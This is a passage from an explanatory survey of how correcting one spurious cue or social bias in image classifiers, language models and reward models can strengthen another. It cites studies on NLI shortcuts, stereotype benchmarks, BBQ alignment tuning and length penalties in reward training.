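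Those photographs also show a limit of methods that refit only the last layer. PEEL, one such method, reached 95.7% on the two-cue Waterbirds but 19.0% on the cats and dogs. The network used for the cats and dogs was trained from random parameters and had apparently never learned to represent the animal.

In practice, nobody knows the contributions in advance, and cues can make one another harder to detect. When Alavi used eight cues, changing one rarely changed a prediction, because the other seven still agreed. A search for changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs. PEEL's search, which measures changes in the score, found all eight, but only because they were all on its list of edits to try.

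## Does the same trade-off appear in language models?

The parts of a sentence are harder to separate than the parts of an image. In the image experiments, researchers could replace a background without changing the bird. In MultiNLI, negation words appear disproportionately often in examples labeled "contradiction", but deleting the "not" from a sentence changes its meaning and may change the correct label.

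### Words that cannot simply be removed

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe this difference with two probabilities. For a feature and a label y, they are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{PN} &= P(\text{label changes if we replace the feature} \mid \text{feature present, label is } y)\\
\text{PS} &= P(\text{label becomes } y \text{ if we add the feature} \mid \text{feature absent, label is not } y)
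\end{aligned}$$

A feature can be described by its probability of necessity (PN) and probability of sufficiency (PS) for a label. A director's name in a film review is low on both, because swapping the name doesn't change the review's sentiment. The word "not" has a high PN for contradiction but a low PS. Joshi and colleagues call both features spurious because neither is sufficient to determine the label, but a good model should ignore the director's name and has to use "not".

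Word overlap between two sentences is also necessary in this sense. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", but no longer follows if we change "doctor" to "guard" in only one of the sentences. But many pairs share most of their words without one entailing the other.

The researchers compared overlap with a feature they had designed to be irrelevant. They added a pair of exclamation marks to some MultiNLI sentences so that the marks went with the label "neutral" 90% of the time. They trained RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on balanced data, then removed each feature from its internal representation by repeatedly finding a direction that reveals the feature and projecting it out. Removing the exclamation marks hardly affected accuracy, but removing overlap caused a large drop on the rarer pairs, such as those with high overlap and no entailment.

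One of their artificial tasks shows why. Each input is a row of ten symbols, and the label is 1 if either the first two symbols match or the symbol 2 appears somewhere in the row, but not both. Suppose 2 appears in half the rows where the first two symbols match and in half the rows where they don't. A classifier that cannot detect the 2 is then right half the time, even if it always detects whether the first two match, because the two features predict the label only in combination.

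Balancing the data is safer, but it doesn't make a necessary feature irrelevant. When Joshi and colleagues trained a model on high-overlap pairs with balanced labels, it did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially when the correct label was entailment. High-overlap pairs mostly test word meanings ("the whole week" and "the entire week"), while low-overlap pairs often require world knowledge. For the exclamation marks, accuracy was similar in both groups.

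Balancing one word can also make another more predictive, an argument that Joshi and colleagues attribute to Schwartz and Stanovsky. Take 200 invented reviews, and discard 40 of them so that "not" no longer predicts the label:

| Phrase | Label | Reviews before | Reviews after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | Negative | 60 | 20 |
| "not bad" | Positive | 20 | 20 |
| "good" | Positive | 60 | 60 |
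| "bad" | Negative | 60 | 60 |

Before balancing, 75% of the reviews with "not" are negative, and "good" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews. After balancing, "not" no longer predicts sentiment, but 75% of the reviews with "good" are positive. This resembles the trade-off in UrbanCars, except that here the correlation between "good" and positive reviews has itself grown.

Such an effect is hard to measure in real text. Testing a model's reliance on word overlap requires sentence pairs with high overlap and no entailment, and writing them means changing other words. RoBERTa-large got 93.6% of such pairs right when they came from MultiNLI but 56.2% when they came from HANS, a test set with constructions that are rare in MultiNLI. Part of an accuracy gap attributed to a shortcut can therefore come from unfamiliar grammar.

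### Shortcuts in the prompt

Larger language models can learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. In *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) survey the shortcuts models use when they learn this way. Some, which they call instinctive, come from the model's earlier training. For example, a model may favour common words as answers, or whichever option comes first or last. Others are acquired from the examples in the prompt. If the examples that mention cities all have negative labels, the model may label a new sentence about a city negative.

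Song and colleagues think instinctive shortcuts can help a model acquire others. In the studies they review, larger models were often more prone to shortcuts, possibly because they learn more from the examples in the prompt. Those models date from 2024 or earlier.

How a language model represents these shortcuts may affect whether correcting one would strengthen another. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven misleading cues in five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The cues included a wrong answer suggested by the user, a misleading pattern in the worked examples, and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. For each cue, the researchers averaged the model's internal state over questions where the cue changed a correct answer, then subtracted the average over questions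 where it did not. The difference is a direction associated with following that cue.

Subtracting a cue's direction from the model's internal state corrected 7–20% of the errors the cue had caused, and at least 90% of correct answers stayed correct. Subtracting a random direction corrected under 5% of the errors. The overlap between the directions for different cues was largest in Qwen and was not significant in Llama or OLMo.

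If two directions of length 1 meet at an angle θ, subtracting α times one of them changes the state's position along the other by

$$-\alpha\cos\theta .$$

Suppressing one cue should weaken the other if their directions overlap, and strengthen it if the directions are opposed (cos θ is negative). In Llama, the directions for the user's suggestion and the fake earlier answer are partly opposed, although both cues point the model to a particular answer. Correcting for one might therefore make the other worse, but this is a prediction from the geometry, not a measured change in answers.

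### Reducing one social bias at a time

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, measured side effects directly, for social stereotypes. They tested ten language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on StereoSet, which covers gender, profession, race and religion. Each question gives a sentence about a person and three possible continuations, one stereotyped, one that contradicts the stereotype, and one unrelated. The benchmark compares the probabilities that the model assigns to them:

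- The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of questions where the stereotyped continuation is more probable than its opposite. The ideal is 50.
- The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage where at least one of those two is more probable than the unrelated one. The ideal is 100.
- The combined score is

$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS}\times\frac{\min(\text{SS},\,100-\text{SS})}{50}.$$

The researchers applied each of four methods to one bias at a time. Logit steering removes a bias direction from one layer, and activation patching removes it from the last five layers. BiasEdit changes some of the model's parameters, and prompt debiasing adds an instruction to avoid the stereotype. Ten models, four methods and four targets gave 160 experiments, each with one score for the targeted bias and three for the others.

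ICAT for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of experiments. For the untargeted biases, it got significantly worse in 31.5% of measurements, or about 151 of 480. Religion had both the most helpful and the most harmful side effects, but the religion set has only 78 questions, so one changed answer moves its stereotype score by 1.3 points.

ICAT can fall without an increase in bias. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 has an ICAT of 72. If its LMS falls to 80, its ICAT falls to 64, although its preference for stereotypes is unchanged. ICAT would fall by the same amount if LMS stayed at 90 and SS rose to about 64.4. Chand and colleagues found that LMS fell on average in seven of the ten models, so a general loss of language modeling ability probably accounts for some of the 31.5%.

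The methods also often failed on the biases they targeted. BiasEdit, which had trained on StereoSet examples, lowered the stereotype score for the targeted bias in 72.5% of its experiments. The other three methods did so in 35% to 45%. Any fall counted as a success, even one that took the score further below 50. When the methods targeted profession, ICAT for profession itself fell by 3.16 points on average. Because the target also got worse, this result does not show one bias replacing another. A plot of stereotype scores alone gives better evidence of that, since many of the experiments that reduced the targeted bias increased another.

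### Gender alignment and questions without an answer

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,847 gender questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark covering nine social attributes. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so, and it clearly reduced the bias it targeted.

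Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous. One describes parents choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher and asks who is the bad teacher, but gives no other information about either. The correct answer to these ambiguous questions is "not answerable". The other half add details that settle the question, so the correct answer is one of the people.

Accuracy on new ambiguous gender questions rose in all three models, from 69.6% to 89.4% in Llama. Over both halves of the benchmark together, it also rose for every other attribute. When the researchers looked at the halves separately, however, accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance had fallen in every model:

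| Physical appearance | Ambiguous, before | Ambiguous, after | Settled, before | Settled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% | 77.8% | 47.3% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% | 43.3% | 67.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% | 85.7% | 66.9% | 75.6% |

Llama also lost 5.6 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and 4.0 on those about disability. Scores for most other attributes improved even on ambiguous questions, by as much as 11.6 points for race in Llama.

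One possible explanation is that training made the models name a person more often. Half of the gender questions had a person as the correct answer, and Paraschou and colleagues think the original models were too cautious on settled questions. Naming someone more often would raise accuracy on settled questions and lower it on ambiguous ones, as happened with appearance. But this cannot fully explain the results, because accuracy on gender and race rose on both settled and ambiguous questions.

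Accuracy also does not show which wrong answer a model chose. On the ambiguous questions, a model that always names the stereotyped person scores as badly as one that names either person at random. The fall in accuracy for appearance therefore shows more unjustified answers, but not necessarily more stereotyped ones.

Some of the figures also need careful interpretation. Mistral often failed to give a valid letter before training, and the reported percentages match its accuracy over valid answers only. If we count invalid answers as wrong, its fall on appearance is about 7.6 points instead of 11. One of the p-values for Qwen on ambiguous questions is 1.611, which is impossible, so the small fall there is less certain. Neither problem affects Llama's 14-point fall.

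### When other biases shrink too

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, found mostly helpful side effects. Their method, HEIMAT, builds sets of prompts that differ only in a demographic word, such as "man" or "woman". It then fine-tunes the model to make the same predictions for every prompt in a set. With prediction distributions p₁ to p_n, the loss is

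$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(p_i \,\Big\|\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j\right),$$

which measures how far each distribution is from their average and is zero when all of them are equal.

The researchers tried to reduce only gender and race bias, then tested the models on all nine bias categories in CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences. A score of 50 means a model shows no preference for the stereotype. The table uses their scores for the seven untargeted categories in three English and two French models.

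| Model | Categories closer to 50 | Categories further from 50 | Average distance before | Average distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 5 | 2 | 13.2 | 8.5 |
| ALBERT | 4 | 3 | 14.8 | 11.0 |
| TinyBERT | 6 | 1 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| CamemBERT (French) | 5 | 2 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| FrALBERT (French) | 6 | 1 | 14.4 | 11.0 |

Of the 35 scores, 26 moved closer to 50 and nine moved away. Some of those nine changes were large. TinyBERT's score for sexual orientation went from 47.6 to 65.5, and CamemBERT's for disability went from 62.1 to 77.3. The categories are small, though, and the CamemBERT change is consistent with a shift in ten of the 66 pairs.

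HEIMAT differs from Chand and colleagues' methods in ways that could explain the contrast. It trains the model to give the same predictions whichever demographic word appears, and this might carry over to words for religion or nationality. It also treats two categories together. Lan and colleagues suggest that the biases are correlated inside the models, so reducing the main ones reduces the others. Chand and colleagues also attribute the harmful side effects they found to entangled biases. Overlap between cue directions can help or harm depending on its sign, so both outcomes are possible.

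The measures also differ, since CrowS-Pairs has no equivalent of the language modelling score. A model that chose at random would score 50 in every category, and most of the original scores were well above 50, so damage that made the choices more random would look like an improvement. BERT's average on a set of language tasks hardly changed (79.2 before debiasing and 79.1 after), which is evidence against serious damage. However, BERT was fine-tuned on those tasks after debiasing and could have recovered some of its ability.

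No study has isolated either difference. A useful check would be to run HEIMAT on Chand and colleagues' models and report the stereotype and language modelling scores separately.

### Penalising long answers

Reward models are closer to the image classifiers, because they learn from labelled data. Developers train them on pairs of answers where a person has chosen the better one, then use the reward models' scores to train a language model. People choose longer answers more often, so reward models tend to favour length itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers correct for this, and cites the image experiments of Li and colleagues as a precedent.

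The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde R = R - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100},$$

where a token is a word or part of one. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models at each value.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
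| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the length penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels, so reward training alone did not cause the shift. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the model went from raising its score through length to raising it through confidence. Penalising length discourages hedging, and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident. However, shorter answers may leave less room to work something out, which could lower accuracy even without any extra reward for confidence.

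The reward model itself did not change in this experiment, so its preference for confidence cannot have grown. A simple case shows how the trained model can still become more confident. If an original model π₀ gives answer y with probability π₀(y), and training also penalises departures from that model with strength β, the best result is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose length and confidence are jointly normal in the original answers, each with variance 1, and have correlation ρ. The reward gives each a weight of 1, and β is 1. Training then raises average confidence by 1 + ρ. If we remove the reward for length, training raises average confidence by 1.

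| Correlation of length and confidence | Rise in confidence, length rewarded | Rise in confidence, length not rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Removing the reward for length increases confidence if shorter answers tend to be more confident, and decreases it if longer answers do. Every row has the same reward model and correction but a different original language model, so testing the reward model on a fixed collection of answers cannot show which row applies. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed collection can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Researchers can distinguish the two by comparing the answers of models trained with and without the correction, provided they also measure the other features.

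### Does agreement or formatting take over?

The length-penalty experiment provides the one direct measurement of agreement with the user, and it found no statistically significant change in how often the model changed its answers to agree. A length penalty could still favour agreement if agreeing responses tend to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that took the author's side were about 125 characters shorter, after allowing for the model and prompt.

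There appears to be no published measurement of this kind for formatting, such as headings and bold type. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on correcting learned preferences and found none that reported enough about other features to rule out a shift. Twelve of the works showed that answers improved after training but did not track a stated set of other biases.

Newer work at least measures several biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type separately. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses benchmarks that cover length, formatting and sycophancy (excessive agreement). One benchmark consists of pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. Because the longer answer often has more formatting too,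 a better score on these pairs cannot show whether the preference for length or the preference for formatting weakened. These benchmarks also use fixed answers, so they cannot show what a language model would learn from the corrected scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correcting some biases and warns that reward models may also favour the phrasing of familiar language models, which would be another cue to measure.

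A correction for length bias can also fail to remove that bias. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that adjusts scores after training. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled the answers to all prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On a set of mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers. These preferences didn't show in the pooled correlation, but they still affected which answer scored highest.

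### How close is the comparison?

In UrbanCars, each cue matches the label at a known rate, but the social-bias studies have no such label. A stereotype score measures which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, and nobody knows how strongly gender or religion predicted anything in the model's training data. Debiasing one category is therefore not the same as removing one cue from a labelled task. The side effects could instead come from general damage to the model, a change in how often it answers "unknown", or overlapping internal directions.

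Ordinary classifiers that make decisions about people are a closer match because they predict a label. Paraschou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chen and others in which improving fairness for one attribute reduced it for another in 57.5% of cases on average. But fairness metrics compare how a model treats different groups and do not directly measure how much it relies on a cue.

Of the language-model studies, the length-penalty experiment comes closest to showing this trade-off. Length and confidence are both imperfect signs of a good answer, and penalizing length changed confidence. But the change happened in the language model, not in the reward model. To reproduce the UrbanCars test, researchers could train reward models on answer pairs in which length and formatting each predict the preferred answer 95% of the time, independently of quality. They could then balance the pairs for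 length alone, retrain, and measure how much adding formatting to an otherwise identical answer raises its score.
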